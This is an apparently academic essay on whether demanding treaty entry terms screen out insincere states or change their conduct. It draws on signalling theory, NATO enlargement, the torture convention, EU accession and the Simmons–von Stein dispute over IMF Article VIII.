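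The treaty effect should also depend on whether other states detect breaches. If they notice only half, the expected loss from a breach in that example falls from 5 units to 2.5. The state that would gain 3 units from a breach now breaks the treaty, and the treaty effect drops from 20 points to 10. If they notice none, the effect drops to zero. Downs and Jones observe that information about compliance is extremely poor for many agreements and often comes from the states' own reports.

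Even when others notice a breach, it has consequences for the government only if they think or act differently because of it. Guzman gives the example of a government that neglects an environmental treaty during a civil war, when parts of the country are too dangerous for its officials. Everyone expected the lapse, so nobody revises their opinion of the government. A breach also has no consequences where foreign governments are indifferent and nobody at home can sue or campaign over it.

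These conditions apply to states that have already joined. A supporter of the constraining view should expect the largest changes before entry, when admission is valuable and members verify reforms. They should expect those changes to last only where someone still monitors compliance after entry.

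## The case that costly entry is valuable because it reveals intent

Entry terms can be useful to members even if they change nobody's conduct. Governments often can't tell which other governments mean to keep an agreement, and a state that accepts burdensome terms gives them some evidence of its intent. On this view, screening helps members learn whom they can trust, so they can cooperate in ways that would otherwise be too risky.

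Suppose ten states apply to join a treaty, and five of them intend to keep its rules. The existing members don't know which five. Sharing a sensitive technology with a new member would gain them 4 if that state intends to comply and lose them 6 if it doesn't. If all ten join, sharing with everyone would leave the existing members 10 worse off (5 × 4 − 5 × 6), so they share with nobody. If the entry terms keep out the five that don't intend to comply, the existing members share with the other five and gain 20, even though no applicant has changed its conduct.

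### Costs paid at once and costs paid on breach

A bare promise is poor evidence of intent, because an insincere government can make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is better evidence, because it is an act that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, chiefly because audiences at home would turn on them. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he was writing about grand strategy and diplomatic crises, not accession to treaties.

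The distinction also applies to accession. A government that loses political support by passing unpopular laws before admission incurs a sunk cost, while one that accepts a court's jurisdiction ties its hands. Simmons's account of the IMF's Article VIII relies on tied hands, since investors punish a government that breaks its commitment. Von Stein suggests that sunk costs explain the record better, because governments that would not comply won't join if becoming a signatory takes enough effort. On both accounts, investors can learn something about future policy from the signature. The accounts differ on whether the burden on an insincere government would come before it signs or after it breaks the commitment.

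This difference matters most after entry. Tied hands still restrain a government whose aims have changed, but a sunk cost gives it no reason to keep complying, because the cost cannot be recovered whatever the government does next.

Tied hands have a different weakness, because somebody has to impose the penalty. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, argues that institutions can impose only limited costs on members that break their commitments, but can also impose costs as a condition of membership and so serve as costly signals. An institution too weak to punish its members may therefore still be able to screen applicants, since the members need only withhold admission until the applicant has met the condition.

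Some acts cost money up front and also change a state's later options. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a government must pay for a mobilisation whatever happens, but the mobilisation also improves its chances if war comes. Bluffing became possible when he put both effects into one model. Reform before entry probably has both effects too, since closing a weapons laboratory is expensive now and makes it harder to resume the work later. Members should therefore be less confident that every state that pays for reform is sincere than Fearon's result implies.

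### When entry terms sort states

Suppose membership is worth 10 to every state. Meeting the terms subtracts 3 from that value for a willing state, which already does most of what they require, and 12 for an unwilling state. The willing state gains 7 by joining and the unwilling one would lose 2, so only the willing join. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show much lighter and much heavier terms.

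| Cost to a willing state | Cost to an unwilling state | Who joins | What members learn about a newcomer's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Both, with net gains of 9 and 6 | Nothing |
| 3 | 12 | Only the willing, with a net gain of 7 | It is willing |
| 11 | 40 | Neither, since they would lose 1 and 30 | Nothing, because there are no newcomers |

The terms sort states only if

cost to a willing state < value of membership < cost to an unwilling state

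Since membership is worth the same to willing and unwilling states, the entry terms separate them only if joining costs the willing less than that value and the unwilling more. A flat entrance fee can't do this at any level, because both kinds of state would join at a price of 9 and neither would join at 11.

A flat fee can help if the terms already cost some states more than others. Adding a fee of 7 to the terms in the top row raises the cost to 8 for willing states and 11 for unwilling ones, so only the willing join. But the terms in the middle row separate the same states at a cost of 3 to the willing. A flat fee can also sort states by itself if they value membership differently, but it may sort them the wrong way. A government that plans to enjoy the benefits and ignore the rules might value membership at 14. With a fee of 12, that government would join, and the willing ones, which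 still value membership at 10, would stay out.

In practice, members have to guess at these costs, so the margin for error matters. If the terms always cost an unwilling state four times as much as a willing one, they will separate the two wherever the willing state's cost lies between 2.5 and 10. If they cost an unwilling state only a quarter more, the range shrinks to between 8 and 10. Within the range, members learn nothing more from stricter terms, and the states that join are worse off, so for screening alone the best terms are the mildest ones that keep unwilling states out.

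The cost of joining can also be an expected penalty, as it is when a state ties its hands. Suppose a treaty requires nothing at entry but imposes a penalty of 12 for a breach. An unwilling state that is certain to break the rules expects to lose 12. A willing state with a one-in-four chance of failing through bad luck expects to lose 3. The treaty then sorts states as in the middle row. But if members detect and punish only half of all breaches, the expected losses fall to 6 and 1.5, and both kinds of state join.

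Making membership more attractive weakens the screen. If its value rises from 10 to 15, the unwilling state accepts the cost of 12 and joins, and members can no longer infer anything from its entry. If that cost was fees and paperwork, the state behaves as before, but if it was real reform, the terms have constrained a state that they would otherwise have screened out. The same distinction applies to the top row, where unwilling states accept a cost of 4. Members should therefore want terms that unwilling states refuse if they mainly want to know whom to trust, and terms that unwilling states will only just accept if they mainly want to change other states' conduct.

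### NATO's criteria and Russia

The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjectured that institutions set stricter membership conditions when they are unsure of states' preferences, because committed states will meet the conditions and others will not. Kydd's *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001) applied this idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Candidates had to meet standards on democracy, civilian control of the armed forces, and the settlement of border and ethnic disputes with their neighbours.

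NATO's requirement that candidates settle border disputes shows how a condition can be harder for untrustworthy states to accept. A government content with its borders gives up little by settling them, while one that hopes to press a claim against a neighbour under the alliance's protection has to give up the claim. In Kydd's account, the criteria helped to identify the more cooperative candidates (screening) and also encouraged states that wanted to join to behave cooperatively (constraining).

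Kydd concludes that enlargement built trust between NATO and its new members but damaged trust between NATO and Russia. Strict criteria could in principle reassure Russia, because an alliance that admits only democracies at peace with their neighbours looks less threatening than one that admits any state hostile to Moscow. Trust may have suffered anyway partly because the criteria produced evidence about the applicants, while Russia's doubts were about what the alliance's members would do together.

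### Signing a torture treaty to show resolve

So far, the states that find entry easy have been the ones that intend to comply. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue that the reverse holds for this UN convention, which requires members to make torture a crime and to extradite or try suspects found on their territory. Earlier researchers had found that autocracies that tortured more were more likely to sign. If signing had no consequences, one would expect every autocracy to sign, but 74 of the 129 authoritarian regimes that Hollyer and Rosendorff studied between 1985 and 1996 never did.

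They argue that autocrats sign to intimidate their opponents at home. A ruler in office has little to fear from the convention, but a deposed one may face arrest abroad. In proceedings that began in 1998, for example, Britain's highest court ruled that Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, could face extradition to Spain. A ruler who will do whatever it takes to stay in power doesn't expect to be deposed. By signing, he shows his opponents that he is confident of staying in power, and some of them give up. Imitating him would be too risky for a ruler less determined to hold on.

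In a simplified version with invented numbers, discouraging the opposition is worth 10 to any ruler, and a ruler who signs and later falls suffers a penalty of 20. A determined ruler with a 15% chance of falling faces an expected penalty of 3, while a weaker one with a 60% chance faces 12, so only the determined ruler signs. These figures match the middle row of the table, but the state that joins is now the one most ready to torture. Both rulers would sign if the penalty were 5, and neither would if it were 100.

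Hollyer and Rosendorff's own model produces the same three outcomes with fewer fixed quantities. The ruler chooses how much to repress, the opposition chooses how hard to fight, and the ruler's chance of survival is repression divided by the sum of repression and opposition effort. The opposition doesn't know how much the ruler values office. At intermediate penalties, only the rulers who value office most sign, and their opponents then fight less hard to remove them.

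The evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. Before signing, regimes that later signed were about 15 percentage points more likely to be in the worst category of a three-level torture index, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Regimes that signed at some point also had roughly half the risk of collapse of comparable regimes that never did, but part of that gap could arise because regimes that last longer have more years in which to sign. In a year-by-year test that largely avoids this problem, Hollyer and Rosendorff again found a lower risk of collapse just after signing, but the estimate is imprecise. Deaths in civil wars also fell after signing, though this finding depends on the very few countries at war when they signed. Most results for strikes, riots and other unrest were indistinguishable from no change.

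Hollyer and Rosendorff caution that the survival results can't be read as an effect of signing, since determined rulers would last longer anyway. The political scientist James Vreeland offers a rival explanation for the association between torture and signing. He argues that dictatorships with several parties torture more because more people dare to oppose the government, and that the same parties press the government to sign. If so, the association has nothing to do with resolve. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that allowing for opposition parties makes the estimated association less certain but not much smaller. They also ask why an opposition would press for a treaty that doesn't restrain the government. Neither side has direct evidence of how opponents interpreted a signature, which is the evidence most needed to support the signalling account.

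Even if the account is wrong about torture, it shows a risk in designing entry terms. A burdensome entry condition reveals whichever trait makes the burden light, and that trait may not be a willingness to comply. The convention's penalty falls on rulers who lose power, so it is lightest for those who are sure of keeping it. By contrast, requiring governments to open their prisons to inspectors before joining would have been hardest on those that tortured most. Whether the convention reduces torture is a separate question.

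### Whether officials avoid promises they may break

Screening by tied hands also assumes that the people who decide whether to join worry about a later breach. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises* (2017), tested this assumption on 95 people from the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. They averaged 22 years of relevant experience.

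Each participant read about a proposed trade agreement. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent mechanism would promptly punish violators by taking away some of the treaty's benefits, while the others read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. Participants then chose one of five bands for the likelihood that they would sign, from 0–20% to 81–100%. They answered again after learning that there was a 50% chance their country would be unable to meet its obligations, and that a failure could damage its credibility.

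At first, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60%, but only 36 did so after hearing about the risk. The number who put it at 40% or less rose from 8 to 34, and the average chance fell by about 15 percentage points. Surprisingly, formal punishment added only about 3 points to the fall. Hafner-Burton and colleagues infer that officials were worried about something else, such as their country's reputation or informal retaliation.

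A measure of patience also supports this reading. Participants made twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. Those more willing to wait reacted more strongly to the risk of a breach, with a difference of about 11 points between the most and least patient. Damage to a reputation builds up over years, so patient people should mind it more. But the researchers didn't assign patience at random, and patient people may differ in other ways.

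The evidence that officials dislike promises they may break is fairly strong, though it comes from Americans considering one imaginary treaty, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing of any risk. The evidence that enforcement has no effect is weaker than Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest when they say they can confidently reject one. With only 95 participants, their estimates are compatible with enforcement causing an extra fall of up to 12 points, nearly as large as the fall itself. All participants also read the reminder about credibility, which may have reduced any additional effect of formal punishment.

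The experiment is also less informative about dishonest governments than its title implies. Participants heard that their country might be *unable* to comply, not that it intended to cheat. In the earlier example with a penalty of 12, this is like raising a willing state's chance of failure from one in four to one in two, which raises its expected penalty from 3 to 6. The officials who drew back behaved as conscientious governments would. A government that plans to break its word might not mind the risk, so reluctance to make false promises could keep out some of the states that members most want to admit.

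### The willing state that stays out

A state's cost of meeting the terms depends on its means as well as its intentions. Suppose a willing but poor state must spend an extra 8 to train inspectors and set up a regulator. Its total cost is 11, so it stays out. A rich but unwilling state with good lawyers may satisfy the terms on paper for 8 and join. Members who infer a state's intentions from whether it joined will misjudge both states.

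Von Stein expects the more common error at the IMF to be that governments ready to accept Article VIII don't sign. The Fund can't compel them to, and some put it off for reasons of their own. She concludes that the Fund is probably better at "screening out bad apples" than at getting good ones to sign. Her statistical evidence of selection is clear for signatories and inconclusive for the rest. At a body like this, joining is stronger evidence of good intent than staying out is of bad intent.

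Members lose when they mistake inability to meet the terms for unwillingness. In the shared technology example, if two of the five willing states were too poor to meet the terms, the members' gain would fall from 20 to 12. The loss grows if members also treat those two states as untrustworthy in other dealings.

Members can sometimes fix this by paying the part of the cost that doesn't depend on intent. If they cover the 8 that any poor state must spend on inspectors, a willing poor state pays 3 and joins, while an unwilling one still faces 12 and stays out. More aid can stop the cost from screening out unwilling states. Another 3 for every applicant would lower the unwilling state's cost to 9, and it would join too.

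Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that flexible terms and opt-out provisions might let governments that are willing but unsure they can comply make demanding commitments without fearing an accidental breach. But an insincere government can use the same provisions, pleading hardship whenever the rules become inconvenient. An agreement with an escape clause can still screen out insincere governments only if members can tell real hardship from an excuse, or if invoking the clause is burdensome enough to deter routine use.

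## The case for easy entry and change from inside

Entry terms that keep out unwilling states also keep out the states whose conduct most needs to change. Supporters of easy entry would rather admit those states and try to change their conduct afterwards. They accept poor compliance in the early years because they expect advice, regular meetings and the example of other members to improve it.

Suppose that 40 of 100 states already keep a rule and 60 don't. A strict organisation admits only states that keep the rule. The 40 join, ten others reform to get in, and all 50 members comply. An open organisation admits all 100, and over the next ten years membership leads 15 of the 60 to start keeping the rule. Only 55% of its members comply, but it has changed the conduct of 15 states, five more than the strict organisation. In this example, the open organisation has the larger effect if membership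 changes more than one in six of the 60 states that didn't keep the rule when they joined.

### Breaches that nobody planned

The managerial school, which Downs and colleagues criticised in 1996, gives one reason to expect such change. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out its position in *On Compliance*. They argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately and that most apparent breaches result from vague wording, weak capacity, or the time large changes take.

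The GATT forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration imposed no quota, but Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. Whether that broke the rule is open to argument. A state's capacity to comply matters most when a treaty regulates private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change what power companies and drivers do. That takes laws, engineers, inspectors and money. It also takes years, so a count of compliant members soon after entry can mislead.

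If these are the usual causes, punishment and exclusion are poor remedies. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their CFC use, as it required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help. The members also agreed to pay much of the added cost of compliance for developing countries, which no earlier treaty had done on that scale. If the protocol had admitted only states that could already report, it would have excluded many that needed help rather than persuasion.

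When a government has no such excuse, Chayes and Chayes rely on discussion. Other members ask it to explain itself and address its justifications one at a time, until it must either comply or openly defy the rule. The 1972 treaty on missile defence, for example, allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union had a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials maintained that the radar tracked objects in space. After years of argument, they admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. But the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, so discussion was not the only pressure on them.

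The managerial account has two weaknesses as an argument for easy entry. Governments can choose vague wording or decide not to pay for inspectors, so a breach that looks accidental may still reflect what a government wants. *On Compliance* also treats states' general willingness to comply as a working assumption that nobody can verify. Its advice on handling well-meaning members is good, but it can't show how many members mean well.

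Meyer argues in *IL/IR Symposium* that vague wording causes disputes rather than non-compliance, because states can't violate a shared understanding they haven't yet formed. Members of a new body may spend years settling what its rules mean, and compliance rates from that period reveal little. If he is right, admitting doubtful states early gives them a part in deciding what counts as compliance, which could help win them over or weaken the rules.

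### How membership might change what a government wants

Technical help works on governments that already want to comply, while socialization is supposed to work on the others too. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel defines socialization as "a process of inducting actors into the norms and rules of a given community" in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, his introduction to a 2005 collection of studies. This definition covers several different processes.

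Arguments and evidence from their counterparts may persuade officials that a rule is right or serves their country well, and they then argue for it at home. Social pressure may lead a government to follow a rule to win approval or avoid shame, even if it dislikes the rule as much as ever. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who studies China, has called this "public conformity without private acceptance." Officials may also copy what other members do, or repeat it until it becomes routine, without weighing the reasons.

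In *How to Influence States* (2004), the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks use the word acculturation for the process by which a state adopts the behaviour of the group around it, whether under pressure to fit in or by imitation. Unlike persuasion, which depends on the merits of an argument, acculturation depends on how much the state identifies with the group. A state can therefore adopt a rule without being convinced that it is good. It may also adopt only the outward form, by founding a ministry or passing a law that has little effect on practice, which sociologists call decoupling.

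These mechanisms should leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What changes first | When other members stop watching | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | Conduct, soon after money or advice arrives | Conduct holds while the staff and money last | States that lacked capacity improve, and states that already had it do not |
| Persuasion | What officials argue in private | Conduct holds | The government applies the same idea to matters the treaty doesn't cover |
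| Social pressure | Votes, speeches and signatures | Conduct slips | The government gives way when it stands alone before an audience it cares about |
| Habit and imitation | Offices, forms and procedures | The routine continues | The government copies other members' arrangements even where they suit it badly |

In *Social States* (2008), Johnston studied whether taking part in international security bodies changed China between 1980 and 2000. China had to meet few conditions to join them. After it joined the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for negotiating arms treaties, it developed a corps of arms control specialists and procedures for them to follow, which Johnston saw partly as imitation. He concluded that China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 largely because of social pressure. The ban made it harder for China to improve an arsenal much less tested than those of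 the United States and Russia, and he found no reward or threat large enough to explain why it signed. In the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss Asian security, Chinese officials who had distrusted such talks came to defend them, which Johnston took as a sign of persuasion.

The test ban is the strongest of these cases because signing went against a clear military interest. But China had finished a series of tests two months before it signed, and it had not ratified the treaty when Johnston wrote. Its leaders had also been opening the country to the world since the late 1970s, which may explain both why they joined these bodies and why they softened their positions. Johnston's detailed study of one country can show how membership might have changed China's positions, but not how China would have acted outside these bodies.

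The effect of social pressure is also hard to isolate because material threats often accompany it. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Japan, a major buyer, had the right to opt out but didn't, and the head of its environment agency spoke of the need "to avoid isolation in the international community." But *On Compliance* reports that the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and that other members had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

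### Whether shared membership draws states together

Statistical studies can cover many more states than Johnston's, but they show less about how any one state changed. Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, compared pairs of states and found that two states' interests became more alike over time when they belonged to more of the same organisations, both worldwide and within regions. The effect appeared only for organisations with a developed structure, and it weakened as the power gap between the two states grew.

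Both limits matter for easy entry. An open forum that holds an occasional conference probably does little to change its members, and even a well-organised body may do little to bring a very powerful member closer to the rest. Stacy Bondanella's dissertation, *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (2009), found more convergence in organisations that gave members more chances to interact, such as those with many subsidiary bodies or those covering many subjects. *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev 2015), a later article by the same scholar, attributes this to officials having more opportunities to persuade one another. Pairs of states with a common culture converged more, as she expected, but similar political systems had the opposite effect to the one she predicted, which is hard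 to reconcile with that explanation.

One objection is that like-minded states join the same organisations. Part of Bearce and Bondanella's answer is that their results fit a slow process better than a quick response to new information. That rules out some alternative explanations, but two states that are becoming more alike for other reasons, such as growing trade, may also keep joining the same organisations.

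States' interests are also hard to measure. Researchers usually infer them from votes in the UN General Assembly, but allies coordinate those votes, so two states can vote alike without wanting the same thing. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?*, interviewed diplomats who described EU members meeting every morning during Assembly sessions to agree a common position. When Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, other members lobbied it. A German official said of such cases, "we keep the pressure up."

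Chelotti and colleagues instead studied the speech that each government gives at the start of the Assembly's annual session, which EU members do not coordinate. A computer program compared the words in each speech with those in the EU's statement and in Russia's, and placed the speech on a scale between the two. A second scale ran from the EU to the United States. The data covered 162 countries from 1971 to 2014, and they tracked how countries' positions changed as they applied to the EU, became candidates and joined.

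On the Russian scale, the estimated shift towards the EU was largest for members, at 0.22, compared with 0.13 for applicants and 0.10 for candidates. Among European countries alone, the figure for members was 0.30, and the estimates for the two earlier stages were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In later years, members continued to move towards the EU on the Russian scale and showed no clear movement on the American one. If governments had only been courting the EU, they should have moved most before entry and drifted back afterwards.

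This is good evidence that membership can keep affecting what governments say after admission is no longer an incentive. It is weaker evidence for easy entry, because the EU's entry terms are among the most demanding anywhere. The measure also can't show which side changed its position. Until 2010, whichever member held the rotating presidency wrote the EU's statement, so part of the convergence may have come from the EU's statements becoming more like the newcomers'.

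The studies in Checkel's collection examined European institutions, where socialization should be easiest to find, but the results were modest. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few via International Socialization*, Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior European Commission officials. Many supported international norms, but she traced that support more to their earlier experience in national politics and ministries than to their years at the Commission. They had largely brought their views with them, which is selection at the level of individuals. Bondanella adds that even when an organisation changes its officials' minds, their governments need not redefine national interests.

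### Talk and conditions in Eastern Europe

*International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) makes the most direct comparison of socialization with entry conditions. She studied how Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania treated their ethnic minorities in the 1990s. Hundreds of thousands of Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia had no citizenship, and Slovakia and Romania had large Hungarian minorities.

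The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Council of Europe and the EU pressed these governments to change their laws. Latvia, Estonia and Slovakia had joined the OSCE when they became independent, and Romania was already a member, so the OSCE could not use admission as an incentive. It tried to influence its members from inside, through visits, letters, advice and resident missions. The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy, and the EU used similar methods but could also make membership conditional on reform.

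Kelley divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one government's handling of one issue. She interviewed 76 people and judged how far each resulting law met international standards.

| What the organisations did | Cases | Law met the standard | Partly met it | Did not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Persuasion and social pressure alone | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| The same, plus a membership condition | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

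When the organisations used only persuasion and social pressure, 8% of laws fully met the standard, about the same as when they did nothing. When they added a membership condition, 74% did. Where domestic opposition was strong, none of the 15 attempts at persuasion alone produced a law that fully met the standard, while seven of the 12 attempts with a condition did.

Socialization looks more effective where opposition was weak. In those cases, Kelley's statistical model predicts a 24% chance of a fully satisfactory law without outside involvement, 74% with persuasion and social pressure, and 99% when a condition was added. The 74% figure is only tentative evidence because it rests on five cases or fewer. With strong opposition, the corresponding figures were 0%, 3% and 57%.

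The Council of Europe's dealings with Romania and Latvia show what can happen when an organisation admits a state before it reforms. The Council invited Romania to join in 1993 and called on it to pass a law on national minorities, in line with the government's commitments. After Romania joined, visiting Council representatives complained that it had only partly met those commitments, and the OSCE also sent appeals. The government made further promises, then formed a coalition with three nationalist parties and dropped the law. Several of its provisions later passed as parts of other laws, but only after the president had left office and opposition had weakened.

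The Council demanded reform from Latvia before admitting it. In June 1994 the Latvian parliament passed a citizenship law that would have let only about 2,000 people a year become citizens, in a country where some 700,000 lacked citizenship. The Council made clear it would not admit Latvia on those terms. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back to parliament, which replaced the quotas within weeks.

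Estonia allows a comparison between persuasion alone and pressure linked to EU membership. The OSCE's commissioner for minorities spent years urging it to give citizenship to stateless children, without success. In July 1997 the EU raised the subject in its assessment of Estonia's readiness for membership. The government took up an amendment that December, days before EU leaders chose which countries to negotiate with. Parliament rejected it twice in early 1998, the EU complained in November, and parliament passed it in December 1998. One member told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

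These results don't show that persuasion was useless. The organisations never imposed a condition without it, and OSCE advice shaped both the content of the reforms and the EU's view of what to demand. Kelley also measured laws passed within a decade, and a change of outlook may take longer. She replies that in several cases persuasion failed under successive governments until an organisation added a condition. Her coding should also have made persuasion look more effective, because she counted any case with only an implied link to membership as persuasion alone.

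Selection is harder to dismiss, because the organisations chose when to attach conditions and may sometimes have done so when a government was already close to giving way. Kelley points out that the organisations intervened more often where opposition was strong, which should have made success less likely. Even so, all four governments badly wanted to join the EU, so a condition set by an organisation with less to offer would have influenced them less.

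### What newcomers say and what they may undo

Politicians often change what they say faster than what they do. Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who were very polite to the OSCE commissioner but mocked his suggestions after he left. When the commissioner warned Slovakia about a draft election law, the foreign minister replied that he had "the honour" to report that parliament had already passed it.

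Chayes and Chayes answer that even insincere promises can matter in time, because citizens take them up. They credit human rights agreements, some of them not legally binding, with helping to inspire the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe. That is plausible, but they don't test it. However, *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, describes Stephen Chaudoin's argument that when an institution condemns a policy, the people who profit from it may fight harder to keep it. In Estonia, a nationalist member of parliament responded to the commissioner's advice on citizenship by calling it a potential danger to the country's independence.

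Newcomers may also change the organisation. Before ten countries joined the EU in 2004, officials feared that they would weaken its common foreign policy. In 1995 the applicants from central and eastern Europe had supported only 25.5% of the EU foreign policy declarations they were invited to join, and several later backed the American invasion of Iraq while France and Germany opposed it. Chelotti and colleagues found, however, that after 2004 the new members increasingly stressed the EU's themes in their speeches. But those ten countries had been vetted for years and were outnumbered by the 15 existing members. In the example at the start of this section, states in breach make up 60 of the open organisation's 100 members, so under majority voting they could rewrite the rule.

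Founders can guard against this by requiring unanimity to change a rule, but a single member can then block stricter rules as well. Treaties that start with light obligations, as the ozone agreements did, often avoid the problem by adding stricter ones in separate agreements. European and North American governments agreed in 1979 to cooperate on air pollution that crosses borders, then negotiated limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. Each state could decide whether to accept each new agreement, so reluctant states could stay in the original one without accepting the new limits. In such cases, easy entry postpones screening until the obligations become stricter. By then some governments may have changed their minds, and members know more about those that have not.

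### When a low bar should work best

Easy entry is most likely to work where governments fail to comply because they lack money or skill, and where few people at home gain from non-compliance. It should also work better in an organisation whose officials meet often and have influence in their own capitals, and where enough members already comply to make compliance the norm. An annual conference of ministers meets few of these conditions, even if many states attend.

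Easy entry may also be the only option when membership is worth little, because a government won't reform to obtain it and strict terms will only keep the state out. Such an organisation loses little by admitting the state, provided that new members can't weaken the rules.

When a government badly wants membership, however, admitting it early gives up leverage, since expelling a member is usually harder than keeping an applicant waiting. Sometimes one organisation can work with a state as a member while another withholds entry. Estonia already belonged to the OSCE, which had long been advising its government when the EU made reform a condition of entry.

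## The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The fullest test of whether commitments screen or constrain states concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict certain foreign payments. In 2000 Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments than similar governments that had not. Von Stein reanalysed her data five years later and concluded that the commitment did little by itself. Both used yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, so their disagreement is about how to account for governments' choice to accept the article.

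### The obligation and how governments accept it

Article VIII covers current payments, such as those for imports, shipping, insurance, travel and interest, but leaves governments free to control capital movements. When a current payment falls due, a country's monetary authorities should make foreign currency available for it. Governments short of foreign currency are tempted to ration it instead, and some do so to favour exports over imports.

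The Fund's Executive Board can also approve a restriction temporarily, so a signatory that restricts payments isn't always in breach. Simmons counted all restrictions as non-compliance without checking which ones the Board had approved. The IMF's *Annual Report on Exchange Arrangements and Exchange Restrictions* (2024) describes the restrictions of all its members.

A country that joins the Fund can keep its existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no end date, and many countries have used it for decades. Simmons estimates that a member has about a 25% chance of accepting Article VIII in its first five years and a 50% chance within 31 years. Governments mostly accept when their neighbours do. When the share of a region's countries that had accepted rose by ten points, the rate at which the others accepted rose by about 31%. Countries borrowing from the Fund accepted at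 a much lower rate, which suggests that the Fund was not using its loans to pressure countries into accepting.

The Fund influences when governments accept Article VIII, because it usually urges them to do so only once they have lifted nearly all their restrictions. Signatories would therefore tend to have fewer restrictions than other members even if accepting it had no effect.

However, a lack of restrictions does not reliably show that a state intends to comply. In the early 1950s the Fund urged a few developing countries to accept Article VIII simply because they had no restrictions, although their finances were not especially strong. One was the Dominican Republic, which restricted payments in every year from 1967 to 1997.

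In the data von Stein used, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%. Other members did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. The dispute is over how much of this raw gap of 50 percentage points the commitment caused.

### Simmons's estimate

Simmons compared signatories with other members in similar economic circumstances. She controlled for the volatility of export and import prices, the balance of payments, currency reserves, economic growth and borrowing from the Fund. She also controlled for the time since a country last restricted payments, because governments that have recently restricted them are much more likely to do so again.

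For a country one year past its last restriction, she estimated an 87% chance of restricting payments without the commitment and 69% with it, a difference of 18 points. The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after a restriction, fell to 2.3 points after five years, and had practically vanished after six.

Part of that decline was unavoidable. Five years after its last restriction, a country without the commitment had only a 5.8% chance of imposing another, so the commitment could not have lowered the risk by more than 5.8 points. It reduced the risk to 3.5%, a drop of about 40%. Simmons argues that the early years matter most, because the economy may still be unstable and the officials who ran the old controls may still be in place.

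She also examined which signatories kept their promise. They restricted payments more when other countries in their region did. A strong rule-of-law tradition, compared with a weak one, lowered the chance of a restriction by 45 percentage points, while democracy made almost no difference. When world interest rates rose, poorer signatories broke the rule less often, although higher rates probably strained their finances. Simmons takes this as a sign that they were competing for foreign capital and guarding their reputations.

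These patterns fit her argument that markets enforce Article VIII, but they are weak evidence that signing mattered. A country with reliable courts might leave payments unrestricted whether or not it had signed, and a non-signatory competing for capital has similar reasons to do so. This part of her analysis covered only signatories, so it could not show whether non-signatories behaved differently.

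Simmons recognised that governments do not accept Article VIII at random, but she did not correct for this. One remedy would have been an instrument, a variable that influences whether a state signs but has no other connection with its later conduct, but she saw no obvious way to construct one. She also cited a reviewer's suggestion that her economic variables very likely dealt with the problem.

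### Von Stein's three equations

Von Stein first found that the share of future signatories restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in the four years or so before they signed. Allowing for economic conditions, countries within four years of signing were 18 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories. Their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

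This could be anticipatory compliance, but she argued that it mostly reflected selection. To separate the effect of the commitment from the unmeasured causes of signing, she used a selection model with three equations:

propensity to sign: z* = θ + wγ + μ

a signatory's propensity to restrict: y*ₛ = αₛ + xₛβₛ + εₛ

a non-signatory's propensity to restrict: y*ₙ = αₙ + xₙβₙ + εₙ

The asterisks mark propensities that nobody can observe directly. A state signs if z* is above zero and restricts payments if y* is above zero. The variables w and x are measured circumstances such as growth and reserves, γ and β are their weights, and θ and α are baselines. The term μ covers all unmeasured influences on signing, and ε covers those on restricting.

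The same circumstances may affect signatories and non-signatories differently because only signatories break a commitment when they restrict payments, so the two groups have separate equations.

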